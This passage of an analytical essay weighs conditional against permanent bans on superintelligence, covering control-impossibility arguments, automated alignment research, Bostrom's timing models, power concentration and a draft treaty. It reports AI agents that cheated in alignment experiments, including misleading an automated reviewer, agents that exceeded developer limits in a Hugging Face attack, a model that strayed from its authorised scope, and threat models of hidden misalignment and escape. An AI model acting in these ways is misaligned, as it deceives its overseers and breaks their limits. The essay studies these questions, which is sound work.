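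*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint that claims five separate proofs of impossibility, is less convincing. One of them is that safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible policies, so a policy picked at random would have no chance of being safe. Fractions also have measure zero among the real numbers, but they are easy to find because people don't search for them at random.

### Yampolskiy's demand for certainty

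Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for longer than almost anyone that nobody can control a superintelligence. He begins *On Controllability of AI* (2020) by arguing that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has shown this for the control of AI.

He then distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because a workout would be good for them. Yampolskiy argues that moving from explicit toward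 delegated control gives people more safety but less control, and that no point on this range guarantees both.

He uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. Suppose somebody orders an AI to disobey. If it obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed, so it can't carry out the order properly. This shows that no machine can follow every possible order, but the same limit applies to soldiers and pocket calculators. An AI could respond to contradictory orders with an error message, which would be harmless.

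He argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser would need values different from ours, since one with the same values would not be very useful. This confuses values with knowledge. A doctor and a patient can both want the patient to be well, and the doctor is useful because she knows more about how to achieve it. People might still object to living under a safe superintelligent adviser that made all their decisions, but that would not show that such an adviser is impossible.

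*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, notes that Yampolskiy's proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans. People are still trusted to fly planes and hold office. But a single pilot can't kill everyone, whereas a superintelligence might, and this difference gives Yampolskiy's position its force. He thinks partial safety is worthless where extinction is possible. In a 2024 remark quoted in the forum post *Designing for perpetual control*, he compares lasting AI safety to a perpetual motion machine, because every new version of a system that keeps changing would have to be as safe as the last.

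This comparison depends on whether each generation of AI makes the next one safer. If every generation carries the same 1% chance of catastrophe, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total stays below 2% however many generations follow. None of the proofs settles whether each generation would make the next one safer. Perpetual motion machines fail because of a known law of physics, but nobody has found a similar law that stops a series of machines from becoming safer.

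The abstract of the journal version of *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) claims only that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". This is very plausible, but the case for a permanent ban needs the stronger claim that nobody could ever control it well enough. Requiring zero risk of extinction would rule out every option, including a ban, because any ban might fail. According to The Singju Post (2026), Yampolskiy now urges developers to turn to narrow AI instead of superintelligence. That may be good advice, but mathematics doesn't prove that they must follow it for ever.

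### An argument about current techniques

Eliezer Yudkowsky is as gloomy as Yampolskiy about what will happen if companies carry on, but he doesn't think safety is impossible in principle. In passages that Yampolskiy's 2020 paper quotes, he says that by calling the problem impossible he means he can't see how to solve it, not that he has a mathematical proof. He also says he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, explains why he thinks failure will kill everyone.

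Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, set out the book's argument in the form of a safety case, the kind of structured argument that engineers use to justify operating a dangerous system. On their reading, the main claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence using current techniques, it causes a civilisational catastrophe. It has four premises, all of which must be true:

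1. Superintelligence is reachable. AI becomes more capable with more computing power and data, and no barrier stops this before superintelligence.
2. It would be unaligned. Developers train these systems rather than designing them in detail, and can neither specify nor inspect the goals that result. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the system would seek it. It need not hate people, because indifference to their survival is enough to kill them.
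3. It would overpower humanity. A misaligned superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage and escape containment.
4. The failure would be irreversible. Nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, and the AI would hide its misalignment until people had already lost control.

The evidence for these premises varies a good deal. Steady gains from one generation of models to the next support the first. Barrett and colleagues accept that this trend roughly describes the past, but ask whether it will continue all the way to superintelligence. For the second, they cite controlled experiments, including one with CoinRun, a simple video game whose training levels always had a coin at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, having learned a goal that nobody intended. This is good evidence that training can produce the wrong goals,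 but Barrett and colleagues note that people dispute whether it applies to large language models. The third and fourth premises rest mostly on reasoning about systems that don't exist.

Because the conclusion depends on all four premises, moderate doubts about each make it much less likely. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 41% chance. That is far too low to support the book's prediction that everyone will die, but most people would still think it far too great a risk to take in order to build superintelligence. Showing that one premise is uncertain therefore weakens the prediction much more than the case for prohibition.

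The words "using current techniques" matter more for the choice of a final goal. The second premise describes systems whose goals emerge from training and remain hidden. If researchers learned to read those goals reliably, or built capable systems in some other way, the argument would have to be remade from the beginning. Barrett and colleagues give one example of an approach the argument doesn't cover, a 2026 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI that makes honest predictions and has no interest in the outcome. The argument therefore supports a conditional prohibition and suggests a condition for ending it.

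Yet Article I of the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, forbids superintelligence "by any means", which is broader than their argument supports. The broad ban has a practical defence, since an exemption for new techniques would tempt developers to relabel old ones. But that justifies forbidding every technique only until somebody shows that one of them is safe. Barrett and colleagues also say the book argues far less fully for two other claims that the case for the treaty depends on: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that countries must enact it now.

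### Using AI to align AI

People who expect current work to succeed hope to align each generation of AI well enough that it can help align the next, slightly more capable one. They don't usually claim to have a theory of how to align a superintelligence. If this approach works, the risk might fall with each generation, as in the more hopeful of the two calculations above.

Anthropic's study of August 2026 is probably the best evidence for this approach so far. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of users, power seeking, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel on one failure at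 a time for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, saw the scores, and read the other agents' findings.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by accident. For each safety benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

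A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale ending at 1 would have closed half the distance. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero. The study also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and it hid another benchmark from the agents.

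The leading method improved the model's score on the secret benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues admit. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The gains were also partial. In comparison runs on flattery, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

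A smaller experiment is closer to what the optimistic plan needs, because a weaker model had to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples. But the two models were close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index, so the result is little evidence that a model could align a much stronger one.

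Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones might tamper with the scoring itself.

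The study's main limit is that it covers only the "well-characterized" failures named in its title, because the agents could improve only what a benchmark measured. There is no benchmark for an AI that behaves well until it can win, as in the fourth premise of Yudkowsky and Soares, since such an AI would get full marks. The study therefore weakens the claim that developers can't shape what training produces, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that misalignment would stay hidden.

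Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues worry about the kind of research that benchmarks can't score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes three ways the plan could fail. The AIs doing the research might sabotage it. They might find no solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Or the research might look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice, so that developers go ahead with false confidence.

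Such errors would also threaten a conditional prohibition, because the same mistaken research could convince its certifiers to lift the ban. People who want a permanent ban can therefore grant that a safe superintelligence is possible and still argue that nobody could tell it from one that only looks safe. This argument seems stronger than any of the impossibility proofs, though better methods of checking could eventually overcome it. It also gives supporters of a conditional prohibition a reason to demand evidence that people can check for themselves.

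### What models did in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can exceed the limits their developers set without the developers noticing. OpenAI learned of the attack a week later, according to Fortune (2026). The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and restarted a large training run on 28 August under stricter requirements.

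OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, seemed to be an improvement. The company describes it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more likely to respect security boundaries and take only the actions its users have permitted. OpenAI's tests included a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, according to its safety documentation. The optimistic case predicts this kind of progress, with developers correcting in one model what went wrong in the last.

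OpenAI also reported that the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, had become harder to monitor, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when nobody can see the reasons for it. A model might stay within its scope because training has made it reliable or because it has recognised that it is being tested, and the written reasoning is one of the few ways to tell which. Automated alignment research is affected too, since Chen and colleagues used the agents' chains of thought to detect cheating. If future agents' reasoning is less legible, developers will find it harder to trust the agents' work as they come to depend on it more.

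In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem before the public had access, so its tests can catch at least some failures. But it had just praised the model's predecessor for staying within its scope. Alignment evidently doesn't carry over from one version to the next without fresh work, and the hope that risk falls with every generation depends on that work succeeding each time.

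Researchers can't extend any of these results, good or bad, to superintelligence with much confidence. Barrett and colleagues sort systems by how far anyone can check claims about them. Developers can test an existing model, though never exhaustively. They can judge its planned successor by earlier models and established theory. A superintelligence has no real predecessors and no mature theory, so nobody can check conclusions about it, or the arguments for them, against experience.

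Larger tests don't remove this difficulty. Suppose a model completed 54,000 tasks without once exceeding its authority. By a standard statistical rule, testers could then be 95% confident that it would exceed its authority less than once in about 18,000 tasks. But a widely used system might perform 18,000 tasks within minutes, and the estimate covers only tasks like those in the test. No model has yet taken a test in which it could really have overpowered humanity, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of how it would behave if it could.

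Failures are limited evidence too. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, that shows its developers' methods were inadequate for that agent, and it makes Yudkowsky and Soares's second premise more credible. It doesn't show that better methods would fail, let alone that no adequate method can exist. The record of 2026 is evidence against building superintelligence with companies' current methods, but it doesn't settle whether the prohibition should be conditional or permanent.

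Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which new alignment failures the next generation of AI will have, using only what developers knew about earlier generations. Developers could check the predictions against each new generation well before anyone reached superintelligence, which would at least test whether lessons from known systems carry over to unknown ones. A long run of accurate forecasts would be a better reason to expect current work to succeed than any score on a known benchmark. However, the forecast about the first system able to overpower its makers would still have to be right the first time.

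## Whether a safe superintelligence would be worth having

Suppose researchers solve alignment, outsiders can check the solution, and the first superintelligence will do what its makers intend. A prohibition that depended only on safety would then end, but a permanent ban would stay in force. Its supporters would need reasons other than the risk of losing control of the machines, and they have several. Their opponents reply that never building superintelligence would itself be a catastrophe.

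### The cost of never building

Very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the part of the universe humans can reach, so each year without it means good lives that are never lived, as Bostrom pointed out in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). But he concluded that a standard utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter whose it is, should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of those possible lives, while extinction would lose all of them. He estimated that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, most writers who use the phrase now mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion into space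 rather than the loss from delay.

By this arithmetic, a ban that lasted a thousand years and then ended would lose almost none of the future's potential value, while a permanent ban might lose nearly all of it. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) has a category for the permanent case. It is a kind of existential catastrophe called permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. The paper's other three classes of existential catastrophe are extinction, reaching maturity in a badly flawed form, and reaching it well but then ruining what was achieved.

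A permanent ban on superintelligence would cause permanent stagnation only if people could not reach technological maturity without superintelligence, which is not obvious. Science went from Newton to gene editing in under 350 years. In another hundred thousand years, human scientists with ordinary computers might cure ageing and settle other stars. The ban would also have to last all that time, although any later legislature could repeal it. The stagnation argument is therefore strongest against a ban that has become irreversible, or one that leaves humanity exposed for so long that something else destroys humanity. A utilitarian who accepts the argument has good reason to want any ban to include a condition for ending it, but very little reason to want that condition met soon.

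### A gamble on a longer life

*Astronomical Waste* will not persuade the many people who don't believe that someone who never exists has lost anything. Bostrom's more recent argument, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), might persuade them because it counts only people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe.

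The simplest version needs one line of algebra. Let L be the years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, M the years they can expect if it is built and goes well, and p the chance that building it kills everyone immediately. Building raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × M > L, which means p < 1 − L/M.

Bostrom sets L at 40 years, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the global median age (a little over 30). For M, he supposes that superintelligent medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). The cut-off is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. A person who wanted only to maximise their expected years of life should accept any risk of universal death below that.

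If alignment is solved, p no longer includes the risk of misalignment, and the remaining risk is presumably far below 97%. Critics therefore have to reject the premises. The table shows that the cut-off depends heavily on some premises and hardly at all on others. The first two figures are Bostrom's, and the rest follow from his formulas.

| Assumption | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 40 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 97% |
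| 40 years without, but only 60 with, because ageing proves incurable | 33% |
| A one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% |
| 1,400 years, with extra years worth somewhat less in a long life than in a short one | 93% |
| 1,400 years, with each year worth 3% less than the one before | 44% |

The last row matters most. At a discount rate of 3%, an expected 40 years is worth about 18 years of life now, and an expected 1,400 years only about 33, so superintelligence no longer looks like a 35-fold gain. Philosophers have long disputed whether people ought to care less about their own distant future, but most people plainly do. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life before it, however, the cut-off would rise from 44% to 72%. Bostrom finds that when the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to build sooner.

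For the fourth row, Bostrom borrows a curve from health economics in which the value of extra years falls slowly as a life gets longer. He grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Some people go further and say that living past about seventy adds little to a life. He replies that they are probably thinking of old age as it is now, with its pain and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence against the idea that old people have had enough of life, but much weaker evidence that anyone values their nine-hundredth year as highly as their fortieth.

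The formula also compares building now with never building, although most people in this debate would rather wait. Bostrom's fuller models include waiting and assume that safety research lowers the risk each year. It is then best to build once another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than would be lost to ordinary deaths in that year. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that point comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. In these models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and often only months. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible and pausing briefly before deploying it, though he denies that the analysis by itself supports any particular policy. In the simplest timing model, never building is best only when death is almost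 certain and research isn't reducing the risk at all.

In some of his results, though, the delay is so long that it amounts to a permanent ban for people alive today, the only people whose interests the model counts. With a 3% discount rate, a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 0.1% a year, the best date is 142 years away. In reality, everyone alive today would be dead by then, but the model keeps a few of them alive because it gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, however old they are.

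The most controversial premise is that only existing people matter. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found this about as appealing as the outlook of someone willing to kill anyone to live longer, and added that earlier generations reasoning the same way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view all things considered, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out. Another commenter defended the premise as a fair description of how people behave, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. But people who have few children can still be horrified at the thought that no more will ever be born.

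Counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk of building superintelligence far below 97%, but not to zero. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off danger of superintelligence against the other dangers that build up while humanity goes without it. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and he noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

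### Whose orders it follows

The only disaster in Bostrom's models is everyone dying. A superintelligence that works as intended could cause other disasters, and these are the main reason some people would refuse it even if it were safe.

Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, argued in 2023 that AI which always tries to do what its operators want would be catastrophic because it would give them so much power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. An obedient superintelligence could replace them all. Even if the first people to control it were decent, Friederich thinks one of their successors would almost certainly abuse the power eventually, leading to extinction or a permanent dystopia.

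This changes Bostrom's calculation considerably, because medicine that extends good lives could extend miserable ones too. Suppose that with probability p people get 1,400 years under a tyranny as bad as the hoped-for life is good. Building is then worthwhile only if (1 − p) × M − p × M > L, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 49%. A worse tyranny would lower it further. Nobody knows the real probability, but someone could fear a 49% chance of dystopia without expecting the machine to disobey.

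One reply is to have the superintelligence serve everybody. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe their proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes converge. Yudkowsky and Soares would include all living humans, because they see this as the obvious compromise for people who agree on little else. They offer the idea mainly as a reason to hope that some non-catastrophic answer exists. It doesn't fully answer Friederich, since whoever could give a superintelligence this goal could also give it a more selfish one. Friederich would have liberal democracies develop AI over generations as a shared social project, so that it lives in a kind of symbiosis with people and doesn't simply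 obey its operators. People would then have to trust the AI's judgement about which orders to refuse, because an AI able to refuse a tyrant's orders could also refuse theirs.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not have this argument now. They say nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal, so it makes no difference which goal would be best. They also think that discussing who gets to choose makes superintelligence look like a prize and encourages countries to race for it. They write that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity," since people can agree on a ban that keeps them alive without agreeing on "aligned to whom?", or even on whether humanity should ever build superintelligence.

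This is sensible advice for building a coalition, but it has two limits. It rests on Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that nobody can aim an AI at all, and someone who thinks companies are already getting fairly good at this has reason to worry about the owners' intentions today. The wording of a ban also can't stay neutral for ever, because a law either includes an exit condition or leaves it out, and leaving it out favours people who never want superintelligence, at least until somebody repeals the law. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the question would be important once people knew how to aim a superintelligence, which is when supporters of the two goals would stop agreeing.

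### Routes to ruin

Power could also be too widely shared. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks people worry too much about whether superintelligence will escape control and too little about what it will discover. Understanding nature deeply enough to cure diseases probably means understanding it deeply enough to create them, just as quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. There may be a cheap, simple way to kill most of humanity that no one has discovered yet, a possibility Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. If it is true, a superintelligence could find such a method much sooner than people working alone, who might take centuries or never find it.

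Nielsen thinks that aligning each system to refuse dangerous requests would not be enough, because armies and some developers who publish their models for anyone to modify won't want systems that refuse. Safeguards are also easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. Some people might want to use that help. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 members, made nerve gas to try to bring about the apocalypse its leaders had predicted.

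Supporters of building often answer that an aligned superintelligence is the only lasting defence. Laws, laboratory inspections and better vaccines buy time, but dangerous knowledge accumulates anyway, and a single failure could be catastrophic. A superintelligence could design defences against weapons before they existed and notice preparations that humans would miss. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom likewise counts protection against new bioweapons and help in avoiding war among the benefits, and argues that the risk of doing without superintelligence is likely to grow as other technologies advance. Even a small annual risk would matter under a permanent ban. If those other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the cumulative chance would reach 50% in about 700 years.

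The word "only" seems too strong, because people have sometimes seen a danger coming and avoided it. Biologists working toward mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might evade every immune system, recently explained the risk publicly and stopped the work. A ban would slow the discovery of new dangers as well as of defences against them, so the 0.1% might be lower without superintelligence than with it. But a permanent ban would have to rely on voluntary restraint or something like it, and nobody has shown that voluntary restraint can work for centuries.

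A lasting defence would require the concentration of power Friederich fears, because to stop anyone anywhere from making the fatal weapon, the guardian would have to watch every laboratory and overrule every other superintelligence. Friederich's and Nielsen's objections are more convincing together, because the obvious remedy for each makes the other worse. Dividing superintelligence among many owners makes tyranny harder but gives more people the means to cause a catastrophe, while keeping it in one place does the reverse. A superintelligence could leave existing governments alone and act only against threats to human survival, but somebody, or the machine itself, would have to decide what counted as a threat. A permanent ban doesn't avoid the problem of power completely, since somebody has to enforce it.

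### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it or building a weapon. The paper starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas have had to pass from one human mind to another to survive. If AI can fill all of these roles more cheaply, that need disappears and people lose much of their bargaining power. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore a strike without losing much income, and perhaps eventually ignore an election.

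Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. A firm that keeps human managers loses business to one that replaces them with AI, and a minister who ignores the AI's advice makes worse decisions than a rival who follows it. The changes reinforce one another, because people who have lost economic power find it harder to get laws that would restore it. Kulveit and his co-authors think humans could irreversibly lose their influence without any AI disobeying an order.

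An optimist can answer that aligned superintelligences would warn people what was happening and help them organise against it. Citizens could also own shares in the machines instead of relying on wages. These are good answers if the AI is aligned with humanity as a whole. But a system aligned only with its owner will help the owner compete, and that competition causes the problem. Shares don't entirely solve it either, because people who have lost all other influence depend on the state to protect their property.

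Alexandr Wang expresses a similar worry from inside the industry in an essay of 22 November 2026. Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of the company's model Claude. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he called the proof humanity's greatest intellectual achievement. He concludes that AI is now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacks only practical know-how and chances to experiment. Progress could then become too fast for humans to understand or monitor. According to TheWrap, he objects to any "handover" of society to AI and wants technology that gives all humans more agency. He strongly believes this is possible, but thinks the whole industry will probably have to leave its "default path".

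Wang is less clear about what this rules out. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. If nobody can control such a system, and a handover is unacceptable, it seems to follow that nobody should build one, even one with good intentions. Wang doesn't draw that conclusion, perhaps because he has in mind a weaker superintelligence, or one that improves slowly enough for people to keep up. In a follow-up the next day, he said that the default path is not inevitable and praised Mark Zuckerberg's call for companies to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he does not say whether Meta's own approach belongs to the default path. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race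 Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari went further, responding to the essay by demanding a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

How bad the loss of influence would be depends on what people want from life. Someone who lived 1,400 healthy, pleasant years with no say in how the world was run would have everything that Bostrom's models count. When a commenter objected that people also want to live in a world they understand, Bostrom replied that most people already don't understand most technology or, to some extent, most institutions, and that AI could explain things better. That is a fair reply about understanding, but influence is a separate matter. Most people who can't explain how a central bank works can still vote against the government that appoints its head. Under a handover, even a well-informed public might have no comparable power.

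### Nobody has been asked

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%, but would think the question was mad. This is his guess rather than a survey result, though it fits Bostrom's remark about the coin flip. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a total prohibition, which even he thinks goes a bit too far, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

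A related complaint is that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient. He replied that the patient presumably does decide, and that someone else can still help by setting out the trade-offs. But a heart patient consents to an operation on one body, whereas building superintelligence would affect about eight billion people whose interests differ. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want it sooner than those who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice recommend, it should build earlier still. A majority vote could easily go against the people with the most to gain.

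Nobody has consented to a ban either. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in each year of waiting, and some of them would surely have preferred to risk building superintelligence. But a majority that forbids it can change its mind the next year, though too late for those who have died in the meantime, while a majority that permits it may never get another vote. The need for consent is therefore a strong argument against building superintelligence without asking, but a poor one for a permanent ban, because a well-informed world might one day say yes. Consent from Haggstrom's majority would then be a condition for lifting the ban, much like the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

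### Getting the benefits another way

People would give up much less under a permanent ban if they could have most of the benefits without superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that they could. He describes the dangerous kind of AI as combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks at least one of these is much easier to keep as a tool. A program that predicts how proteins fold does one thing very well and pursues no goals of its own, and an assistant with wide knowledge that acts only on request has little autonomy. Aguirre thinks such tools can deliver most of what people hope for from AI, including new medicines and faster science, while humans keep making the decisions. He argues that superintelligence would take power from humans rather than give them more.

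Bostrom shows that tool AI could also greatly reduce the number of deaths caused by delaying superintelligence. Raising the average remaining life from 40 years to 100 would lower the simple cut-off only from 97% to 93%. But suppose people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year delay would then cause about as many deaths among existing people as a delay of less than ten years would now. That would make a long prohibition attractive even to those who care only about people alive today. Tool AI would have to be very successful for this to happen, however, and Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Some of those delays would also apply to a superintelligence's medicines, unless it could predict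 their effects so well that regulators stopped requiring trials.

It isn't clear whether narrow tools can solve ageing. Protein folding has a precise goal and plenty of data to learn from, whereas reversing ageing might require noticing connections across dozens of fields, which is what general intelligence is for. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Claude, a general-purpose model, rather than a program built for mathematics, which suggests that generality helps even with specialised problems. But a mathematician was working with Claude, so the proof may also show how much an AI can contribute under human direction. Free Press Journal reports that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid.

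Keeping such systems as tools may be harder than building them. Customers pay for an assistant that finishes the job by itself, so a company that withholds autonomy will lose sales unless the law binds its competitors too. Tools also don't remove Nielsen's worry, because an AI that designs medicines only when asked will design a pathogen if the wrong person asks. And they can't provide the constant protection that supporters hope to get from an aligned superintelligence. But tool AI leaves jobs that machines can't do alone, so people would probably keep more of the bargaining power that Kulveit and his co-authors expect them to lose.

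The other proposed substitute is to make humans more intelligent, through genetic selection or engineering, or perhaps through devices connected to the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares favour this, but apparently as a route to superintelligence rather than a replacement for it. Their proposed treaty has no end date, yet Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence built after a very long delay, with genetically engineered geniuses helping humanity through the transition. A child born with such genes in 2027 would begin serious research around 2050, so the treaty would have to hold at least until then. Nielsen objects that the danger comes from what greater intelligence can discover, whether it runs on neurons or chips. He adds that a company able to connect computers to people's brains might also be able to change how they think. Enhanced humans would at least grow up among other people and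 have to live with the results of their work, but they could also become a ruling class that nobody else was clever enough to challenge.

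## Whether a ban could last

Waiting for genetically enhanced researchers would take a quarter-century or more, but a permanent ban would have to hold for as long as anyone could break it. The most detailed design for a long prohibition is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft agreement of November 2025. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, think the halt might have to last for decades. A permanent ban would need an enforcement system at least as extensive.

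### MIRI's draft agreement

A halt in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrict others, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft agreement therefore has the United States and China lead a coalition that nearly every state would join, partly to get access to AI chips and partly to avoid sanctions. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement day to day.

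The draft limits training by the number of operations:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model. This is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and some models of 2025 exceeded it.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must hand over their code and data in advance and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
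- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.

Between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them but could not train them for more than another 10^23 operations. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a hidden one would be fairly harmless with the algorithms of 2025. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips from its size and power use. They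 are unsure about one with 1,000 chips and expect detection to be difficult below 100. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

People could still run existing models in the declared data centres, so inspectors would have to distinguish this from training new ones. Inspectors could use cameras and power readings, or repeat a sample of the declared work to check that it matched. Training moves far more data between chips than running a model does, so slow cables between chips would hinder training but still let people run models. Where no method gave enough assurance, the operators would have to switch the chips off.

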